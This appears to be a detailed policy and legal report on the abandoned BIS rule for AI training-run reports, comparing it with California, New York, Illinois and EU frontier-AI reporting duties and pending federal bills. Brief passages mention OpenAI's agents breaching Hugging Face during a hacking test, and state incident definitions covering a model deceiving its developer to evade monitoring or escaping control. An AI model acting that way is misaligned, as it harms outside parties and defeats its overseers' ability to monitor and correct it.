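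Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer. He revoked dozens of Biden's other orders the same day. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, directing his advisers on science, AI and national security to work with agency heads to review everything done under the old order and identify actions that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed.

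BIS had written its proposal to carry out section 4.2 of Biden's order, so the review covered it. Neither BIS nor the White House appears to have announced what the reviewers decided about it.

### What revocation did in law

The proposed rule cites three sources of authority: the DPA, Executive Order 13603 and Executive Order 14110. President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13603 in 2012 to delegate the president's DPA powers to federal departments. Trump revoked only Executive Order 14110. BIS was therefore no longer instructed to collect reports from AI developers, but it kept the power it had used for years to demand information in industry surveys. It could have used that power to send the same companies another mandatory questionnaire immediately.

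Revoking the order changed nothing for the companies, because a proposed rule is not binding. The revocation also did not withdraw the proposal. A proposed rule has no general expiry date and stays pending until the agency adopts or withdraws it.

In theory, BIS could still have adopted the rule after January 2025. It would have had to delete the revoked order from the list of authorities and rewrite the preamble, which relied on section 4.2 throughout. The thresholds, filing dates and topics for questions were in the regulation's text and did not depend on the order being in force. The public comments would have been a bigger problem because they described the models and chips of 2024. A company could have argued in court that BIS was relying on an outdated record, so a new round of comments would have been safer.

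If BIS had issued a final rule before 20 January, revoking the order would not have repealed it. Trump's officials would normally have had to repeal the rule through a new rulemaking, with its own proposal and comment period. Congress could also have cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets both houses overturn a recent regulation by simple majority if the president agrees. Even with a final rule, companies might never have sent a notification, because new administrations routinely postpone rules that have not yet taken effect.

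### The entry in the Unified Agenda

The government published the Spring 2025 edition of the Unified Agenda in September 2025, more than seven months after the revocation. It still listed BIS's reporting rule (RIN 0694-AJ55) at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*. Taken at face value, the listing meant that the Trump administration was about to finish the rule even though it had revoked the order behind it.

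A rule listed in the "final rule stage" will not necessarily be finalized. According to the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions-2026* (2026), this stage covers rules for which an agency plans to publish a final rule "or to take other final action as the next step". Withdrawing a proposal would presumably count as a final action, so the entry is consistent with a plan to drop the rule. The center, which compiles the agenda, also notes that agencies are not legally required to follow it.

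Officials may also have left an old entry in place, though BIS revised other entries between the two editions, which is some evidence against this. "Export Control Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", a separate rule on chip exports, became "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The title of the reporting rule also changed, adding the words "Establishment of" to match the title of the published proposal. Somebody probably edited the entry and still left the rule where it was. But such a small correction could have been clerical, and it is little evidence of what BIS intended.

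The least likely possibility is that BIS intended to adopt the rule. No official is known to have said so, and in January 2025 Trump had ordered agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one. That order exempts national security regulations, so BIS might have avoided the requirement, but it would still have had to defend a Biden-era reporting rule to a White House that called Biden's AI requirements unnecessarily burdensome.

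The next edition came out online on 3 July 2026 and in the Federal Register on 14 August, according to LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) includes rules completed since the previous edition, Spring 2025. Agencies list withdrawn rules under "Completed Actions", so if BIS had withdrawn the proposal in those ten months, it should appear there.

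Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarized the department's 2026 entries in separate lists of short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn rules. The reporting rule is in none of them. The firm did list several other old projects that BIS had withdrawn, including one on export controls for brain-computer interfaces. But it was summarizing rules that affect international trade, and it left out at least two other BIS rules from the Spring 2025 edition that mainly concern paperwork, one on reports of arms-sale side deals and one on electronic filing under a nuclear inspection agreement. It could easily have left out the AI reporting rule for the same reason.

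The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 is better evidence that BIS had lost interest. It names BIS's three most important planned rules, which concern AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. It also mentions plans to amend the set of regulations that includes those on industry surveys, where BIS would have put the AI reporting requirement, but the only example it gives is the copper rule.

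BIS does not appear to have published a final rule or a notice withdrawing the proposal. As of October 2026, it seems to have abandoned the proposal in practice without formally ending it. Companies have nothing to file either way. The lack of a formal withdrawal would matter only to a future administration that wanted to revive the proposal, and that administration would probably start again with new thresholds.

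### Two chip-export rules that are easy to confuse with it

Two other Commerce Department projects, both concerning exports, led to headlines about a Biden AI rule being rescinded or an AI rule being withdrawn.

The AI Diffusion Rule is the better known. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, Commerce issued it as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025, with effect from 13 January. It required licenses to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced models. Part of the confusion arises because BIS also used the number 10^26 in that rule to decide which models' weights needed a license. But the Diffusion Rule could have applied to a company only if it sent something abroad or gave foreigners access to it, whereas the reporting proposal would have covered even a model that never left the United States.

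The Diffusion Rule was in force, so the Trump administration could not just ignore it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that this announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress, and the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. BIS plans to rescind it formally in the same rule that sets up a replacement. The reporting proposal had never taken effect, so there was nothing to stop enforcing. This probably explains why the Unified Agenda used the label "Rescinding" for the Diffusion Rule but not for the reporting proposal.

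The other project was a draft rule that would have restricted exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world without US approval. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the website of the White House's Office of Management and Budget changed on 13 March 2026 to show that the review by other agencies had ended and the government had withdrawn the draft. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department said its new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework, again meaning the Diffusion Rule.

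| | Quarterly reporting proposal | AI Diffusion Rule | Chip-permit draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Reports on large training runs and clusters | Export licenses for chips and model weights | Export permits for AI chips |
| Furthest stage | Published for comment, September 2024 | In force, January 2025 | Draft sent to other agencies for review |
| Later history | No final rule or withdrawal notice | Not enforced since May 2025; BIS plans to rescind it | Withdrawn on 13 March 2026 |

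### The January 2024 survey and its data

BIS sent its January 2024 questionnaire to AI developers under its existing survey regulations, so the questionnaire did not depend on the proposed rule. The companies had answered long before Trump revoked the order. The revocation removed the reason for a second survey but did not cancel the first one or give companies a right to get their answers back.

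BIS has not disclosed what it has done with the answers since then. It does not appear to have published any findings, even in the aggregated form it uses for other industries, or to have announced another round of questions. The last official account is the Commerce Department's October 2024 statement, which described the topics the companies had covered.

The survey answers are probably still in BIS's files, because federal agencies may not destroy records except under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. It is unclear whether anyone reads them. The confidentiality clause in section 705 still protects them, even though the order that prompted the survey was revoked. They would be of limited use today, because they describe models and plans from early 2024, before any known model had crossed 10^26 operations.

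A records request for the blank questionnaire would be more likely to succeed than Aaron Holmes's request for the companies' answers, because the questionnaire contains no company's information. The questions would also show how far BIS thought its survey power reached. SIIA complained about questions on whether a company would "pause" development, which suggests that BIS asked about more than the industry's capacity.

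### Does section 705 reach routine AI reports?

Opponents had attacked the legal basis of the reporting duty well before BIS published its proposal. In March 2024 a House oversight subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Mercatus Center made similar complaints about the DPA. The disagreement is partly about policy, but it also involves a real legal question that will come up again if any administration wants AI reports without a new statute.

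Critics can point out that section 705 exists to help the president administer the rest of the DPA. Congress wrote the DPA to help the government buy what it needs for defense and expand production of it, so a demand for information should help with one of those tasks. Asking how many chips a company has easily meets that standard, but asking whether a chatbot would help a terrorist looks more like consumer safety regulation of AI, which Congress has never authorized.

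The statute's history gives critics some support. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the original DPA also had titles that let the president control wages, settle labor disputes and restrict consumer credit. Congress let those titles expire, and the remaining ones mostly concern supply.

The broader text supports defenders, since section 705 expressly allows regulations, reports and industry studies and lets the president judge what is appropriate. Congress has also widened the DPA's definition of national defense since 1950, and presidents of both parties have used the wider definition. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* notes that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used the DPA against COVID-19, that Biden also used it for clean energy, and that the second Trump administration has used it to increase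 mineral and energy production. The government has a fair case that a law it can use for heat pumps also lets it ask about software the military wants to buy.

The quarterly schedule is a separate weakness. The part of section 705 about "industry studies" suggests a project with an end, and the statute requires officials to define the scope and purpose of each inquiry before they begin. The proposed rule would have created a standing reporting duty, with a new questionnaire every three months and no end date. Defenders could reply that BIS already runs a permanent reporting system under the DPA, in which American companies must report their offset agreements every year. These are side deals, such as promises to buy local parts, that foreign governments demand when they buy weapons. But Congress called for reports on offsets in the statute itself, so critics could argue that Congress says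 so when it wants regular reports.

Recent Supreme Court decisions would have helped the critics less than they might expect. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. A reporting duty on at most 15 companies is unlikely to raise such a question. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but it accepted that Congress can explicitly give the executive discretion. The words "in his discretion" in section 705 seem to do that.

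BIS would probably have won in court on most of the rule. Its questions about supply, reliability and the protection of model weights obviously relate to military purchasing. The requirement to report red-team results on misuse by outsiders is harder to defend. BIS argued that the results would help the government decide where to invest, but it's difficult to see why that would require quarterly reports. A judge could have struck down that requirement and kept the rest.

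No court appears to have ruled on these legal questions, and Trump ended the dispute by revoking the order. A company cannot normally sue over a proposed rule, because courts review only an agency's final actions. A recipient of the January 2024 survey could have refused to answer and made its argument if the government went to court to enforce the survey, but none is known to have done so.

### A statute that keeps expiring

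Most of the DPA lapses unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, and section 705 is not among them. BIS's power to demand information under that section therefore has a time limit, which the proposal did not discuss.

The deadline passed on 30 September 2025 without a renewal. Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, reported that most of the statute had expired, though the section on reviewing foreign investment remained in force. The lapse lasted about six weeks. Congress then moved the expiry date twice:

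- in November 2025, to 30 January 2026;
- in December 2025, through the annual defense bill, to 30 September 2026, as the updated *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records.

If the reporting rule had been in force, the filing date of 15 October 2025 would have fallen during the lapse in the DPA, and it is unclear whether companies would have had to file. Section 705 opens by giving the president his power while the DPA is in effect and for two years afterwards, so a company that skipped the notification would have been taking a risk. But the expiry clause lists the sections that survive, and a company could have argued that Congress would have included section 705 if it had wanted it to continue. Six weeks was too short for a court to settle the question. Congress ended the lapse by changing the date in the expiry clause, which suggests that it wanted the powers to run without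 a break.

The same gap could open again, because an expiry date of 30 September always falls 15 days before the October filing date. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service described a House bill, H.R. 7688, that would amend the DPA and extend it by five years. Unless Congress passed that bill or another extension by the deadline, section 705 has been in the same doubtful position since 1 October 2026. That would affect BIS's ordinary surveys of shipyards and chipmakers as much as any new attempt to question AI developers.

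## Reporting duties that exist now

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of 2 December 2026, Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), and no federal statute requires developers to report their training runs. The most similar reports that companies must file go to California and the European Commission, and from 1 January 2027 companies must also file them with New York and Illinois. All three states use BIS's threshold of 10^26 operations, but their reports mostly cover risk assessments and accidents, whereas BIS wanted reports on training itself.

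### California's three-month summaries

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law in the country on the safety of the most advanced AI models, known as "frontier" models. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

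AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a point BIS left open. The law covers only companies that have used, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves, so it does not cover a small firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model.

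"Large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must give the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they have made of the catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. They must do this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The law does not define internal use, but the term would naturally cover a company's engineers using an unreleased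 model to write code.

The developer picks any alternative schedule and notifies the office in writing, but the law does not require the office's approval. A company could therefore try the semi-annual schedule that the trade associations wanted from BIS, if it could defend that interval as reasonable. There are also no common filing dates, so officials can't compare companies as of the same date.

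California's summaries and BIS's proposed notifications are both quarterly but have little else in common. A company would have notified BIS of a training run it was planning, whereas it reports to California's Office of Emergency Services once employees are using a model and it has assessed the risk. A company could not avoid reporting simply by never assessing risk, because it must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses internal use. But a vague framework would leave it a lot of discretion.

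The state could learn about dangerous abilities in a model that staff already use sooner than BIS would have. A company that sends summaries every three months would report an assessment within about 92 days, even if it made the assessment just after sending a summary. Under the federal proposal, the delay could have been as long as 136 days if BIS took two weeks to send its questions.

The revenue test creates a gap that BIS's proposal did not have. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations without having to send the state any summaries. It would still have to report accidents and publish basic facts about any model it released.

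California legislators originally intended these internal assessments to be public. According to a California Assembly analysis, they later amended the bill to remove internal models from the public disclosure requirements and require confidential summaries to the state instead. The law also exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so outsiders will learn no more from them than they would have from BIS.

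### Reports after something has gone wrong

SB 53 also requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

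- someone gaining unauthorized access to a model's weights, altering them or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

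California's law requires the kind of event-triggered report that the safety groups wanted BIS to add, with a deadline they might have accepted, but its trigger is much narrower than the ones they proposed. A company whose model weights were stolen on 16 July might have waited until 28 November to report the theft under BIS's proposed schedule, but California's law doesn't require it to report the theft at all unless somebody is hurt.

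The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the definition applies in practice. It injured nobody, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents that leading AI companies have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The remaining ground for a report is deception. OpenAI had set up the test to elicit hacking, so it might have owed California a report if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to evade its monitoring, and if this had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Lawyers could still be disputing both conditions when the 15-day reporting period ended.

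A bad test result isn't an incident either, so a company that discovers its model can break into well-defended computer systems has no fixed deadline for telling the state. Its main duty is to publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model. Large developers' reports must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

For finished models, California's requirement works better than BIS's proposal would have. Assuming that GPT-6 Astra used more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI had to publish such a summary by 3 September 2026, when it began releasing the model to selected customers. BIS would have received OpenAI's next regular answers on 28 November, 86 days later. But California's law doesn't guarantee any disclosure before release, when officials could still discuss the model with the company. Developers may also redact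 trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, putting a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of it, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repeats California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a critical safety incident almost word for word. It also requires the three-month summaries but is stricter than California on timing, because the office must agree to any other schedule a company requests.

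New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A company therefore can't delay the report by investigating until it is certain, as several of the triggers the safety groups proposed to BIS would have allowed. But New York kept California's narrow list of incidents, so the faster deadline will apply to very few events.

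New York also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contact people. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and may fine a company $1,000 for each day it has no statement on file.

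Registration serves part of the purpose of BIS's first notification, which was to identify the companies working at this scale. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so a new name on New York's list could be the first public sign that another company is doing so. But the statement need not include a particular model, training date or number of operations, and the list will leave out companies below the revenue threshold.

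Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the provisions on safety frameworks and audits follow a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, companies must send summaries every three months to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They must also report incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, and renew their registration every year. The clause on summaries also allows another reasonable schedule, but it is so badly drafted that it's unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule or only to later updates.

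The audits are the largest difference. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's requirements on frameworks, public reports and summaries. The auditor must be able to see unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

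BIS had planned no routine outside check of this kind. An Illinois auditor could discover that a company left one of its assessments out of a summary, but it is hard to predict whether auditors will look that closely. The act requires them to report on compliance and internal controls, which a cautious audit firm could do without judging whether the model is dangerous.

Both states let their attorneys general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's legislators cut their maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly analysis. These maximums are all far above the DPA's $10,000 fine, though none of the three states' civil penalties includes prison.

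### The European two-week notice

The EU's AI Act bases a reporting duty on computing power, as BIS's rule would have, but it sets no regular reporting schedule. *Article 52* (European Commission) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most, after the model meets the condition for posing "systemic risk" or "it becomes known that it will be met". The EU presumes that a model meets this condition if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Decoded*, 2024), a tenth of BIS's threshold. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 33 models had reached the European threshold and only two had an estimate above the American one.

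The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. In practice this means an estimate of operations, which BIS didn't require in its quarterly email. The provider may argue in the same notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission learns of such a model by other means, it can classify the model as posing systemic risk, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

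The difference between the designs is clearest for a run that a company decides on and finishes between two BIS filing dates. In the earlier example, a company decided on 20 July on a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations that lasted from 1 August to 12 September, and BIS would have heard about it too late or not at all. Developers know roughly how many operations a run will take when they plan it, so under the European rule the notice would be due by 3 August. Even if the company waited until the run passed 10^25 operations, about three and a half days in, the notice would be due by 18 August, with 25 days of training left.

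A loophole may undo much of this advantage. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model still in training, and that it owes no notice until it offers the model in Europe. The words "becomes known that it will be met" suggest that legislators wanted earlier notice. But a company training a model only for its own use would have a good case for never notifying the Commission.

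The European notice also covers one model at a time, and companies don't have to file regular reports afterwards. Unless officials find the model themselves, they therefore can't tell a company with no large runs from one that has ignored the rule. BIS's fixed reporting dates and affirmations of no applicable activities would have made the two easier to tell apart.

According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the duty applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. An American company that plans to sell a very large model in Europe must therefore notify officials in Brussels, but has no equivalent duty to notify its own government.

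| Duty | What triggers a report | How soon | What it contains | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS proposal (never in force) | A training run above 10^26 operations or a very large cluster, current or planned within six months | Next quarterly date, then 30 days to answer questions | A list of activities, then answers on training, security, weights and tests | BIS |
| California (since January 2026) | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | A summary of the assessment | Office of Emergency Services |
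| California (since January 2026) | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour reports |
| New York (from January 2027) | Both of California's triggers | Every three months or an agreed schedule; incidents in 72 or 24 hours | As in California, plus a registration statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
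| Illinois (from January 2027) | Both of California's triggers | Every three months or another reasonable schedule; incidents in 72 or 24 hours | As in New York, plus yearly audit reports from 2028 | Emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents and audits |
| EU AI Act | A model above 10^25 operations, or certain to be | Two weeks | Evidence that the model meets the condition | European Commission |

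### What the federal government receives

Federal officials depend mainly on what companies choose to share. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes AI policy under Trump as relying primarily on voluntary industry pledges and executive orders.

One voluntary channel is the AI Safety Institute at NIST, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In August 2024, shortly before BIS published its proposal, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Government staff may learn more by testing a model themselves than by reading a company's written answers. But such agreements bind only the companies that sign them, and staff can test only models that already exist.

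On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these three commitments requires companies to report to the government. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, so companies may voluntarily send that person information.

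The government can sometimes act without a reporting rule. CNA reports that in June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Officials can learn about models in use from customers, the press or the company itself, but they have far fewer ways to learn about a training run that has not started.

Several bills would create federal reporting duties, and the closest to what the safety groups asked of BIS dates from 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), it would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. That would cover a test that revealed such a capability but caused no harm, which none of the three state incident rules covers.

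The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require incident reports within 15 days to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a company to slow or shut down a system. The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). With H100 chips at $2 an hour running at a third of top speed, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations, so the cost test alone would cover training runs somewhat smaller than BIS's threshold. The same sum will buy more operations as chips become cheaper to run.

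The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have covered that breach. The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes incidents during red-teaming and applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, applies only to developers of models above 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stronger state laws survive, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would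 impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, under which companies would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, BIS's parent agency. Outside evaluators would register with the department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The research budget test would cover well-funded laboratories without revenue, which California's law leaves out.

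None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what shape their AI legislation would take. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Meanwhile, the state duties are not secure, because Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in general.

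### What companies no longer expect to report

The most distinctive part of BIS's proposal would have required companies to list the training runs they planned for the next six months. No American law in force or due to take effect in January 2027 requires this. The European notice can serve a similar purpose for a single model, though there is disagreement about how it applies to models still in development. Accounts of the federal bills mention incidents, audits and dangerous capabilities, but no advance list of runs.

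None of these laws, including the European one, requires cluster reports. A cloud provider that owns 200,000 AI chips but trains no models has no duties under the three states' frontier-model acts. Officials therefore have to infer who has that much hardware from company announcements, electricity use and satellite images.

The state laws also lack BIS's quarterly questionnaire. New York requires companies to name someone to receive inquiries from officials but sets no deadline for answering them. State officials mostly get summaries that companies write, while BIS could have asked each quarter about concerns raised by the previous answers. State law does cover some of the same subjects. For example, large developers in California must publish how they protect unreleased weights, though not in enough detail to help someone steal them.

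Little of this information will reach the federal government automatically. California and Illinois expressly let officials forward incident reports to it, but their forwarding clauses do not mention the three-month summaries. New York's office has discretion to send both to "other governmental entities," so it could become the main way federal officials see the regular risk assessments that companies must submit by law.

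New York also has the most promising way to restore something like BIS's notifications. Its act lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, and the office could try to use this to require notice of planned training runs. But the act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so it may not cover a model that a company plans to train in Texas and has not yet offered to anyone.
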